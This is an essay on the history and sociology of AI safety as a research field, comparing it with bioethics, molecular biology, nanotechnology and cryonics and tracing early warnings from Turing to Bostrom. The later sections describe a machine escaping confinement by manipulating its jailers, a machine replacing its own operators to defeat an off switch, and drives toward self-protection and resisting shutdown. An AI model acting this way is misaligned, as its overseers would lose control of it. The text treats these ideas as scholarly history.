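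A movement's key resources include jobs, prestige and organisations, and the most basic are money and places to publish. A shortage of academic jobs can help a movement by making young scholars discontented, but its members eventually need secure posts, according to a set of reading notes on the paper, *R5* (2023). Movements usually recruit through personal contact, so they benefit from access to laboratories, conferences, research retreats and especially departments with graduate students.

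Framing means presenting the movement's ideas so that other people see them as relevant to their own concerns, and giving members an identity. A movement attracts scholars if joining it fits their picture of the kind of thinker they are. Members distinguish themselves from rivals and tell stories about how their movement began. These stories help make the movement look legitimate, so historians should be careful with any field's account of its own origins, including AI safety's.

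Only the proposition about complaints from high-status people concerns whether a movement emerges. The other three concern whether it succeeds, but they also matter to whether a field exists, because a movement without paid positions or a way to train newcomers is not yet a field. A donor may therefore have been important to the field's existence even if they had nothing to do with the first people who took up the problem.

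A condition that makes an outcome "more likely" need not be necessary, or even common. Suppose that 5% of dissenting groups have a high-status leader and that 10% of these turn into movements, compared with 2% of the rest. A high-status leader makes success five times as likely, but 79% of the movements still arise without such a leader. The Singularity Institute's three founders had no academic standing, which suggests that complaints from high-status people were not necessary for AI safety research to begin, but does not refute Frickel and Gross.

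Two parts of the theory come closer to claiming that a factor is necessary. The first is that success is "contingent upon" framing, which implies that a movement will fail if its members never make their ideas relevant to anyone else. This may well be true, but nearly every movement does some framing, so it does little to explain which ones succeed. The second is in the argument for the proposition about high-status complaint. Little points out that Frickel and Gross also treat grievance as a necessary condition there, because it makes people psychologically ready to join. High status among the dissatisfied helps, but only the dissatisfaction is necessary. That requirement is also close to trivial, for the reason Ragin gave about grievances in social movements.

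Little also thinks "general theory" is too grand a name for these propositions. He regards them as generalisations about what helps or hinders a movement, with only sketches of the mechanisms. That limits their use for explaining a single case, because a historian could show that AI safety had money, meeting places and persuasive writers and still not know which of them affected the outcome.

### Genetic toxicology

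Frickel had already studied one such movement. His book *Chemical Consequences* (2004) is about genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals and other agents damage genes. Hermann Muller reported in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and in the 1940s Charlotte Auerbach and J. M. Robson showed that mustard gas does too. For more than twenty years afterwards, geneticists used such chemicals mainly as laboratory tools, and few studied whether everyday chemicals were harming people's genes.

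At the end of the 1960s, a group of geneticists argued that food additives, pesticides and drugs might be causing mutations that people would pass on to their descendants. In 1969 they founded the Environmental Mutagen Society, with Alexander Hollaender of Oak Ridge National Laboratory as a leading organiser. They collected the scattered literature in an information centre at Oak Ridge, ran courses and workshops, and published handbooks of test methods. Frickel argued that new knowledge and public concern about pollution could not explain the field's emergence without this organising by scientists.

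The case matches all four propositions. Hollaender and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, another early supporter, had high status. Oak Ridge had staff and money, and the workshops brought in recruits. The founders could describe mutation to geneticists as a threat to future generations and to toxicologists as a hazard they should test for. In 1973, Bruce Ames and his colleagues used a quick bacterial test to show that many carcinogens cause mutations, so the founders could then also appeal to people worried about cancer.

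The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Frickel published the theory a year after the book and clearly had the case in mind. It is also hard to say what would have happened without the society. American regulators grew more interested in toxic chemicals during the 1970s and would probably have wanted tests for genetic damage anyway. The geneticists' campaign may therefore explain when genetic toxicology emerged and what kind of field it became better than why it emerged at all.

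Frickel has himself warned about relying on single cases. In Muehlhauser's interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), he said he would most like to see comparisons across disciplines and countries. He also wondered whether new fields come in waves, as political protests do. Social psychology and criminology took shape in the 1930s, and in the 1970s universities created degree programmes in women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies. An early protest movement can give later ones enthusiasm, networks and political openings. If research fields work the same way, when a field emerges may depend partly on which other movements are active at the time.

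### What holds a group together

Two other ideas often appear in discussions of research communities, although neither was meant to explain how one begins. The first is the political scientist Peter Haas's idea of an epistemic community, whose members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Haas developed it in work on pollution in the Mediterranean, where governments with conflicting interests agreed in the 1970s on a joint cleanup plan. He gave much of the credit to ecologists and marine scientists who agreed about the problem and gained influence inside their governments. Countries where these scientists were strongest tended to support the plan most actively.

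The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina studied the daily work of research and used the term "epistemic culture" for the practices and arrangements through which a field comes to know things. *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compares particle physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in collaborations of hundreds, where no individual could claim an experiment as their own, and they spent much of their time studying how their own detector behaved. The biologists worked in small laboratories, usually on their own projects, and handled their materials directly.

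Haas's idea helps explain how a group stays united and influences governments, and Knorr Cetina's helps explain why two groups of scientists produce knowledge so differently. Both ideas assume the group already exists. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied both to AI safety in 2024, and could therefore say a lot about the field's character without having to explain why anyone started it.

According to *R5*, Frickel and Gross suggest that movements emerge more easily where researchers work as individuals, while a collective culture helps a movement become established. This would make sense, since a lone theorist can change direction without asking anyone, but a large collaboration can offer newcomers jobs and training. If so, a habit of working individually may help researchers start a field but make it harder to establish later.

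### Field-builders who had read the theory

MIRI published the interview with Frickel on its website on 28 July 2014. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, conducted it. He opened by summarising the definition of a movement and all four propositions, and later asked who might use such research in practice.

Frickel replied that in applied terms the theory was "something like a recipe" for organising experts to change their discipline, though it was still under development. He thought the most obvious users were academics who wanted to redirect research in their own field. He thinks ideas win when their supporters build networks and alliances, and that new ideas are "necessary but insufficient" as an explanation. Many scientists believe that the best new ideas win, which he considers largely mistaken.

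The conversation shows that Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, one of the field's two founding organisations, knew the theory in detail just before the field began to grow quickly. It did not cover AI, and it does not show that MIRI changed its plans as a result. Muehlhauser later joined Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, where he continued to study how fields grow.

This makes the theory harder to test on AI safety. A sociologist would normally check whether the field had recruitment sites, such as courses, and whether its members framed their ideas to suit machine learning researchers. But if field-builders set up courses because they had read that recruitment sites help, those courses would be poor evidence that fields usually grow that way. The theory would gain support if the courses brought in many researchers who would not otherwise have come, but a sociologist would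 need to know who would have joined anyway.

The Singularity Institute opened five years before Frickel and Gross published their paper, so their theory cannot have influenced its founding. The Future of Humanity Institute opened the year the paper appeared, and the paper is very unlikely to have influenced it. Events before 2005 are therefore a fair test of the proposition about emergence. AI safety is an exception to that proposition, because its first organisation began without high-status leaders. The three propositions about success are harder to test fairly, because most of the field's growth came after 2014.

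## What happened in bioethics, molecular biology, nanotechnology and cryonics

Historians can partly check a claim about what AI safety research needed by looking for the same condition in other fields. Muehlhauser did this at Open Philanthropy in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which describes eight fields and movements. He preferred ones that donors had deliberately tried to grow, and mostly chose cases that had good published histories and resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016. The foundation expected to apply the lessons to that research first.

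He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases much more quickly, and he warned that his impressions of the quicker cases were more likely to be wrong. He read or skimmed more than fifty books for the project, but wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement. Bioethics, nanotechnology and cryonics are the closest parallels to AI safety, because each began with a small group whom an established profession regarded as outsiders. Molecular biology was not among the eight cases, but historians have argued for decades about whether one donor created it.

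### Bioethics

For most of the twentieth century, Americans treated doctors as the authorities on medical ethics. New technology then raised questions that doctors' organisations had not answered. Hospitals had too few dialysis machines and had to choose who would get one, and ventilators could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working. There were also scandals, such as the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left about four hundred poor black men with syphilis untreated, without telling them what disease they had, so that it could watch the disease progress.

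Theologians, and later philosophers and lawyers, began to work on such questions full time and called themselves bioethicists. Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center, the first major institute, in 1969. Callahan had expected a staff of four or five at most, but by the end of the 1970s the center had 15 people and a budget of nearly $1 million. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University, in 1971. Within three years that institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

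Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, in *Observing Bioethics* (2008), thought it "highly likely" that bioethics "would have been stillborn" without foundation and federal money. The full passage, reproduced in Open Philanthropy's notes to Muehlhauser's report, lists many funders, including the National Institutes of Health, the National Endowment for the Humanities, IBM, the Exxon Education Foundation, and several Rockefeller and Kennedy funds. If they are right, money was necessary, but there were so many funders that probably no single one was.

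Fox and Swazey's evidence is weaker than the word "stillborn" suggests. They say they know of no data for comparing the sources of bioethics funding over time. A list of grants shows who paid, but not what the recipients would have done without the money. *Book Review Observing Bioethics* (Fisher, 2010) also notes that Fox and Swazey had taken part in the field for forty years, so they were judging a history that included their own work.

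Muehlhauser estimates that donors and other early funders spent $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. His impression is that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without the donors, which is a weaker claim than Fox and Swazey's about whether the field would have existed at all. Callahan recalled that none of the Hastings Center's large foundation supporters regularly made bioethics grants after the 1980s, to his centre or to anyone else. The field survived, so it did not depend on them by then, though it may well have at the start.

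In *Before Bioethics* (2013), the philosopher Robert Baker blames the American Medical Association for American doctors' loss of control over medical ethics. From 1903 until the 1970s, the association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles according to his own conscience. Judges, officials and legislators who needed authoritative answers could not get them from organised medicine, so they turned to outsiders.

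In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a proposed commission to study the ethics of new medical technology, and many doctors objected. Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told the senators that the commission would be "an insult to your doctors". The surgeon Owen Wangensteen could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers would help. But the medical profession had not studied these questions itself, and Congress eventually set up a commission.

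Baker's best evidence is a comparison with Europe, where doctors faced the same new technology and research scandals also occurred. Maehle (2025), in *Robert Baker, Making Modern Medical Ethics*, recounts that in the 1960s the London physician Maurice Pappworth accused British clinicians of using patients as guinea pigs. But European medical bodies had kept their authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities and did not involve bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service handled the shortage of dialysis machines by limiting treatment to younger patients, without a public debate. Europe had some bioethicists, but Baker describes them as second-tier authorities.

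Europe had new technology and scandal but did not get an independent and powerful profession of bioethicists, so those two factors cannot have been enough to produce one. They may still have been necessary, because without hard new cases, judges and hospitals would have had less reason to ask anyone for advice.

The comparison is much weaker evidence that the doctors' silence was the missing factor. America also differed from Europe in its courts, its health insurance and perhaps the money available to would-be bioethicists. Separating these causes would require a country where doctors had abandoned medical ethics but nobody funded an alternative, or one where bioethicists had generous funders but the medical profession kept its authority. Baker's explanation is also compatible with Fox and Swazey's. The doctors' silence could have created a demand for advice, while grants paid for people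 ready to give it.

Mohr complains in *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics* that Baker says almost nothing about how formal codes affected ordinary doctors. If most doctors had always done what they thought best, the association's silence may have changed little in practice. In a 2024 book, Baker himself gave more of the credit to whistleblowers and activists. Maehle, reviewing that book, suggests that some readers will prefer to credit political changes in American health care, the two institutes and the spread of hospital ethics committees. He adds that ethics committees were influential in the Netherlands too, so the Dutch case may not be as clear a contrast as Baker's argument needs.

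Bioethics spread very quickly once institutions wanted it. According to figures from Baker that Muehlhauser quotes, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, and fifteen taught nothing on the subject. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course, and in 2008 all 59 schools in another survey did. Hospitals changed even faster. A 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds found ethics committees in 4.3%. A presidential commission encouraged hospitals to set up committees and published a model law, and by 1985 the share had reached 60%, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of hospital. Three years later, the body that accredits American hospitals began requiring them to have a committee or an equivalent.

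Foundations paid for the first bioethics institutes, but they could not have created the demand for ethics committees in hospitals across the country. Their money may have had its most lasting effect on the field's character. Publishers had seen no market for medical ethics textbooks, so when schools introduced courses, the obvious choice was *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who had both worked at the Kennedy Institute. Generations of doctors learned to reason with its four principles: autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. Theologians had entered the field first but had less influence on what it became. Philosophers joined in large numbers after a 1974 conference, and Callahan remembered a constant struggle to get them even to tolerate theologians at project meetings.

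AI safety had a similar opening, since most AI researchers in the 2000s ignored the possibility of losing control of advanced systems. But judges, hospitals and legislators needed answers from bioethicists about current patients, while nobody in government had to make decisions about an uncontrollable machine in 2000. Demand from institutions may help explain AI safety's growth after 2023, but it cannot explain why anyone founded the Singularity Institute.

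### Molecular biology

The mathematician Warren Weaver took charge of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he wondered why scientists seemed to know so much more about atoms than about people. He thought biologists could catch up by borrowing tools from physics and chemistry. From 1933 the foundation prioritised this work and paid for research with X-ray crystallography, isotopes and ultracentrifuges, which spin samples fast enough to separate large molecules. Weaver called the programme "vital essences", then "experimental biology". He coined the term "molecular biology" in 1938, fifteen years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

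Donors and their admirers tend to give Weaver most of the credit for molecular biology. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, from an association of donors, credits the foundation with rooting the field "almost singlehandedly". The Rockefeller Foundation itself says that Weaver launched the field by building relationships among researchers and choosing grants carefully. A web forum post, *A report on scientific branch creation*, repeats the claim that he "basically created" the field by funding it very early. The post also reports that even in the mid-1940s, scientists who moved into molecular biology from physics or biochemistry thought they were taking a gamble. This supports the importance of early grants, because a donor can make such a move much less risky.

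Historians disagree about how much of this to accept. Robert Kohler's article on Weaver as a manager of science described an active patron whose division chose problems and supported scientists who would work on them. Pnina Abir-Am challenged the foundation's reputation in 1982. According to García Deister's summary in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), Abir-Am held that the foundation sped up the spread of molecular methods through the life sciences but did not directly bring about molecular biology. García Deister extends the argument to the operon model, François Jacob and Jacques Monod's 1961 explanation of how bacteria switch genes on and off.

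Several historians replied to Abir-Am, including Edward Yoxen, who doubted that the transfer of technology from physics to biology had been as central to the programme as she thought. According to CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, historians have also asked whether the foundation's policies concentrated power unfairly and failed to sustain promising lines of research. If they did, a list of the discoveries the foundation paid for exaggerates its net effect, because the list leaves out the work it held back.

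The dispute is partly about what "molecular biology" means. Weaver was funding it from 1933 if the term means the use of physical and chemical techniques to study living things. But it can also mean the study of how genes store and use information, and most of the central discoveries in that field came in the 1950s and 1960s, when his programme had ended or was ending. A historian can therefore accept that Weaver's money mattered a great deal to the older work and still doubt that it created the field that won the Nobel Prizes.

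It is also hard to tell whether a donor created good research or only recognised it. Weaver looked for promising scientists, so many of his grantees would probably have done well without him. The best test would compare them with equally promising scientists he turned down. Polio and cancer charities also funded some of the field, including the phage group. That makes Rockefeller money look more like a contributing cause than a necessary condition, although the charities' money may have come too late to replace Weaver's grants of the 1930s.

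The claim that the foundation shaped the field's character is easier to defend. Kay argues in *The Molecular Vision of Life* that the foundation and leading scientists at the California Institute of Technology steered biology towards a shared view of what science should do for society. She could be right even if some kind of molecular biology was inevitable, because with a different patron the field might have drawn less on physics or put different questions first.

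### Nanotechnology and cryonics

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposal to build tiny machines, called assemblers, that could position individual atoms to make almost anything the laws of nature allow. K. Eric Drexler popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. It began in the 1960s, but by 2015 companies had preserved only about 250 people.

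Cryonics and nanotechnology both had committed supporters. The hope of escaping death was a powerful motive for cryonics advocates, and Drexler's supporters campaigned for nanotechnology for decades. Both fields also had some money, mostly from philanthropists, who kept them going. Muehlhauser suggests that both may have grown slowly partly because of how their advocates treated other scientists.

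Advocates of nanotechnology and cryonics wrote for the public and courted the media before they had done much technical work. They got plenty of attention, which annoyed chemists and cryobiologists (scientists who study how living tissue responds to cold), who thought ideas with no convincing science behind them were getting more notice than their own research. Some of these scientists also assumed, wrongly, that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by criticising and dismissing the established fields, which were the natural place to find recruits and research grants.

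The established scientists then tried to keep the newcomers out. According to the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists passed over colleagues with links to cryonics for promotion within their professional societies or asked them to resign, and changed the societies' rules to keep cryonicists from joining. They also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Muehlhauser warns that Darwin's account may be biased.

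Drexler lost his place in his own field publicly. In December 2003 a chemistry journal published an exchange of letters in which the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley insisted that molecular assembly was impossible. Two days later President George W. Bush signed a law that allocated $3.7 billion to research at the molecular scale. According to a profile of Drexler by Ed Regis that Muehlhauser quotes, Drexler's supporters had hoped the law would fund work on assemblers, but it earmarked nothing for them. Most of the money went to new materials made with variations on ordinary chemistry.

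Drexler inspired part of the enthusiasm for nanotechnology, which is a large research field, but the field is mostly chemistry and materials science. His case shows that founders can make a subject popular and still lose control of what its researchers study. Something similar could happen to AI safety if people working under that name came to study mainly the reliability of ordinary products.

A simpler explanation for the slow growth of both fields is that their central claims may be false. If assemblers cannot work and nobody can revive a frozen person, friendlier relations with scientists would not have helped much. Some advocates may also have turned to the public because scientists had already rejected them, in which case publicity did not cause the initial rejection. Muehlhauser says he is very uncertain whether early publicity and hostility made much difference. Better evidence would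 come from a field with equally doubtful claims whose advocates had first spent ten years on technical work and treated researchers in neighbouring fields with respect.

A new field can probably survive hostility from an established profession if it can find both researchers and support elsewhere. Doctors resented bioethicists, but bioethicists could recruit philosophers and theologians, and courts and hospitals wanted their advice whether or not doctors approved. Drexler needed chemists to do nanotechnology research, and no court or regulator had any reason to make them cooperate. AI safety's first researchers could write about decision theory without help from AI laboratories, but later experiments on the most capable models required access to those models, and therefore much better relations with the people who built them.

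| Field | Early money | Relations with neighbouring professions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Foundations and federal agencies | Many doctors objected, but courts, commissions and hospitals wanted advice | Became a standard part of medical training |
| Molecular biology | Rockefeller Foundation and medical charities | Grants brought biologists together with physicists and chemists | Became a dominant part of biology |
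| Molecular nanotechnology | Some, mostly from philanthropists | Leading chemists rejected it | Government money went to other nanotechnology |
| Cryonics | Some, mostly from philanthropists | Cryobiologists tried to exclude it | Remained outside normal medicine |

All four fields had committed people and outside money, so both may be necessary, but they were not enough. The two fields that flourished also had established scientists or institutions that wanted what they offered. Because there are only four cases, and two are so alike, this is little more than a reason to look for such demand in the history of AI safety.

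### Lessons from fields that mostly succeeded

Muehlhauser drew two main conclusions from his wider set of cases. First, people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a research field, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and new centres, and these often work. Second, fields differ enormously in whether they depend on a few large donors, many small ones, governments or companies, in whether donors plan the field's growth or wait for good proposals, and in how much of that growth comes from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

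American geriatrics, the medical care of old people, is his standard example of the obvious methods. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million for training, research centres and new courses, and many of them worked well. But geriatrics already had journals, textbooks and professional societies when the foundation made it a priority in the early 1980s, so the grants can explain how fast the field grew but not why it existed.

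Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions, had an energetic researcher, Henry Manne, before it had its largest donor. Manne ran courses for law professors and judges and raised the money himself. The John M. Olin Foundation learned of the field through him and later became by far its largest funder. By 1990, 40% of American federal judges had attended one of Manne's seminars. Donors to the wider conservative legal movement achieved very little at first, spending millions on regional law firms that won few important cases. A critical report in 1980 persuaded many donors to change strategy, and firms founded around 1990 did much better.

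Outside events mattered more to environmentalism. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who named air and water pollution as a problem that deserved more government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. Foundations gave seed money to nearly every environmental organisation that opened in those years, but major donors paid for hardly any of the roughly 12,000 local events of the first Earth Day. A senator wrote the 1969 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. It became one of the movement's most useful legal tools, though the large environmental organisations had almost no part in passing it.

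These cases are strong evidence that fields grow in different ways, but they are a poor guide to how often any method works. Muehlhauser looked for cases in, among other places, a collection that Open Philanthropy describes as covering what its compilers considered a hundred of the "highest-achieving foundation initiatives" since 1900. He also needed good histories, and people seldom write histories of fields that died early. Cryonics and nanotechnology were the only two cases he presented as examples of stunted growth, and even they had survived for decades and attracted several books. If most successful fields had fellowships, the fellowships may have helped, or donors may have funded them everywhere, including in the many fields that failed.

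Successful fields are still the right cases for testing whether a condition is necessary, but the sample has to be representative. Muehlhauser started from histories of philanthropy, so most of his cases would involve major donors even if the typical research field never had one. Animal advocacy comes closest to a counterexample because it relied on members and small donors for most of its history, but it is a political movement, not a research field. A better test of whether AI safety needed its rich patrons would start with a list of successful research fields compiled by someone who didn't know who had funded them.

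## Warnings about machine intelligence before there was a field

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that people could lose control of intelligent machines. Over the next four decades, other mathematicians and computer scientists set out many of the arguments that AI safety researchers would later use, but none of them started a research community. American bioethicists organised far faster, opening their first major institute in 1969, while hospitals were still getting used to dialysis machines and ventilators.

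### Four mathematicians

Turing, who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer before the Second World War, discussed the subject in two talks. In one he considered keeping intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought people should still feel humbled as a species. In the other he predicted that thinking machines would soon overtake human beings, after which "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which discusses the same danger. Turing liked to joke, and scholars disagree about how seriously he meant these remarks. He did not suggest research on how to prevent such an outcome.

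Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Bynum writes in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that Wiener began to write and lecture about its social and ethical effects soon after the Second World War. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article for *Science*, Wiener (1960) used the example of a new checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He argued that people might not understand what a fast learning machine was doing until it was too late to switch it off. Its makers therefore had to be sure at the start that they had given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

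One of Wiener's examples was a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum output and bankrupts its owner by making more bottles than it can sell. Another was a machine that controls nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might achieve a winning score and destroy the country. Wiener urged scientists to keep imagining where their work might lead, but he did not propose a research programme.

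I. J. Good worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, and the two talked about intelligent machines, as Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. IBM later asked Good to assess the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns. His 1959 report for IBM described an "explosion" in which machines design better machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline that Muehlhauser posted to LessWrong as lukeprog, quotes Good's view that this could lead to utopia or human extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

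Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected the hard part to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could then match a human baby with much more money, and a baby Newton with slightly more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a better one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, and wanted the United Nations to control a single such machine.

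Good's better-known 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Only about four of the paper's more than fifty pages are devoted to ultraintelligent machines and their value, and much of the rest is about how brains represent meaning. AI researchers had a chance to hear these ideas, because the paper was based partly on a talk given to the artificial intelligence sessions of an engineering conference in January 1963, according to a note quoted in *Good 1964*.

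In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers, the one clear proposal of the period for an organisation. He hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. He also explained why an off switch might fail. A clever machine could recommend who should operate it, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. The paper appeared in the first issue of an environmental journal, where few AI researchers were likely to see it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) was apparently the first article to cite it for its discussion of superintelligence.

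In 1998 Good wrote that "extinction" should probably replace "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. This was probably a change in how likely he thought extinction was, rather than the U-turn Barrat calls it, because Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more pessimistic from the start. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium sponsored by NASA, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought laws against it would only ensure that someone else built it first. He also thought confinement would fail, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers would have years, by its own clock,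 to find "helpful advice" that led to its escape. Built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, he argued, so competition would favour machines without them.

Vinge did suggest research projects, but they were mostly about combining people with computers, which he considered an easier and perhaps safer path to superhuman intelligence. His essay found readers among the Extropians, technology enthusiasts who ran an email list. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated it there with Vinge. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute two years later, also took part.

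### A technical proposal from inside AI

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, built "softbots", programs that carry out tasks on a computer. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Weld and Etzioni asked how to define harm formally, how a program could avoid it without too much computation, what should happen when avoiding harm conflicts with an order, and when a program should stop people from harming themselves.

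Suppose a user tells a softbot to free some disk space, and it deletes the only copy of an important document. To prevent this, Weld and Etzioni introduced a constraint called *dont-disturb(C)*, where C is a condition such as "every file either still exists or has a backup on tape". A plan satisfies the constraint if everything C requires that was true before the program acted is still true after each action. The program need not repair violations that already existed.

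Before adding an action to its plan, the program checks whether any effect of the action would break a constraint. Deleting the document without a backup would break one, so the program must either make a backup first or refuse to delete the file. A weaker constraint, *restore*, allows temporary changes as long as the program reverses them at the end, for example by recompressing files it decompressed to search. An order from the user overrides *restore* but not *dont-disturb*.

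The method assumes that the program knows everything relevant about the world, that nothing else changes it and that every action has a predictable result. Weld and Etzioni presented it as an illustration, listed many open questions and called on other researchers to join them. Their problem closely resembles the "negative side effects" in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 technical agenda, though they were not writing about superintelligence or extinction. The US Navy's research office and the National Science Foundation helped pay for the work, so a researcher in the 1990s could get public money to study and publish on how to stop an AI system from doing harm, without any special donor.

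### Why no community formed

A plausible reason for the long delay is that nobody had a system to test the worry on. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, contrasted AI with genetic engineering, where biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions. The biologists could already modify genetic material and needed to act quickly, whereas AI researchers called their own progress somewhat disappointing. The lack of a system to test may have kept most AI researchers away, but it did not stop people willing to work on theory. The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute both opened before any such system existed.

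AI's funding collapses explain less about why no community formed around the early warnings. British support shrank after a critical report in 1973, and the American market for expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, collapsed in the late 1980s. Wiener and Good had published their best-known warnings before either setback, when AI was growing and its researchers were optimistic. The collapses may have made it harder to start a community in the 1970s and 1980s, when AI researchers had reason to avoid grand predictions, but they cannot explain why none formed in the 1960s.

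The lack of a career path fits the evidence better. Wiener and Good were established professors who could write about the danger without needing a job in it, and neither seems to have trained students to continue that work. A younger researcher would have had no obvious post to apply for, an obstacle Ben-David and Collins considered decisive for new disciplines. But a lack of posts hinders a field's growth more than its beginning, and the Singularity Institute's founders got round it by creating their own organisation.

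Science fiction inspired some of this work but also hurt its reputation. Weld and Etzioni took their question from Asimov, and Butler influenced both Turing and Wiener. Good still felt he had to insist that his concerns deserved attention outside science fiction. Burden and colleagues recall that by 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees, who took other threats to humanity very seriously, was placing Vinge at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for other AI researchers, Selman remembers that in 2009 warnings came from outside the discipline and seemed too alarmist. These accounts are good evidence that the subject had a low reputation in the 2000s. There is much less evidence about its reputation in the 1960s, when *Science* published Wiener.

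The warnings also gave sympathetic readers little to do. If Good was right in 1965, the sensible response was to build the machine soon, and if Vinge was right, nobody could prevent or contain it. Only Weld and Etzioni offered technical problems that a graduate student could start on, but they did not connect those problems to human survival. Good's 1970 proposal for an association was the right kind of response, but he apparently never set it up himself. No single obstacle seems strong enough to have kept a community from forming for half a century, but together they meant that anyone who started one would need to care a great deal about a distant danger and be willing to work without colleagues, experiments or professional credit.

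### What the arguments of 2000 to 2014 added

Yudkowsky turned the worry into a design problem. He used the term "Friendly AI" for a system whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity. He first proposed that the system's main goal should be to become friendlier, and that it should revise its idea of friendliness as it learned from experience. He later suggested that it should carry out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, at least where they would agree. Burden and colleagues describe this as a design philosophy, since it leaves open questions such as how much agreement is enough.

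In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to develop the same "drives", even if nobody programmed them in. A system cannot achieve its goal if it stops running, so it has a reason to protect itself, whatever the goal is. It has similar reasons to acquire resources, improve itself and resist changes to its goal.

Bostrom expanded this into instrumental convergence, which covers any behaviour useful for a wide range of goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, which implies that a machine would not necessarily work out what is right and do it just because it was clever enough. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, and a system could be very skilled in this sense and still aim only to make paperclips.

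Omohundro and Bostrom argued that the danger follows from pursuing nearly any goal competently. A reader could dismiss earlier examples, such as Wiener's bottle factory and Good's machine that chose its own operators, as odd cases. The framework also produced precisely defined problems. Nate Soares and colleagues studied a machine that maximises expected utility and has a shutdown button. The machine has an incentive to keep its operators from pressing the button if shutdown has lower utility than its other options, and to get them to press it if shutdown has higher utility. If the operators try to make it indifferent to shutdown, it may take large risks and cause a shutdown whenever they go badly.

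The main weakness is the assumption that an advanced system would behave like an ideal maximiser. Burden and colleagues point out that people are generally intelligent without obviously maximising anything, so machines might be too. The assumption still let researchers make calculations before they had any advanced systems to study, and it strongly shaped the early field.

It is much harder to argue that the field needed these arguments to exist. Most of the founding arguments came after the Singularity Institute opened in 2000. Yudkowsky published his first long account of Friendly AI in 2001, Omohundro wrote about AI drives in 2008, and Bostrom's paper on orthogonality came out in 2012. Yudkowsky and Bostrom also developed their arguments while running institutes.

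### Who reached the worry independently

If several people had the central ideas independently, the field probably did not need any one person. But counting names would overstate how many discoveries were independent, because many of these writers had met or read one another. Turing and Good were colleagues, Vinge quoted Good at length, and Yudkowsky debated with Vinge.

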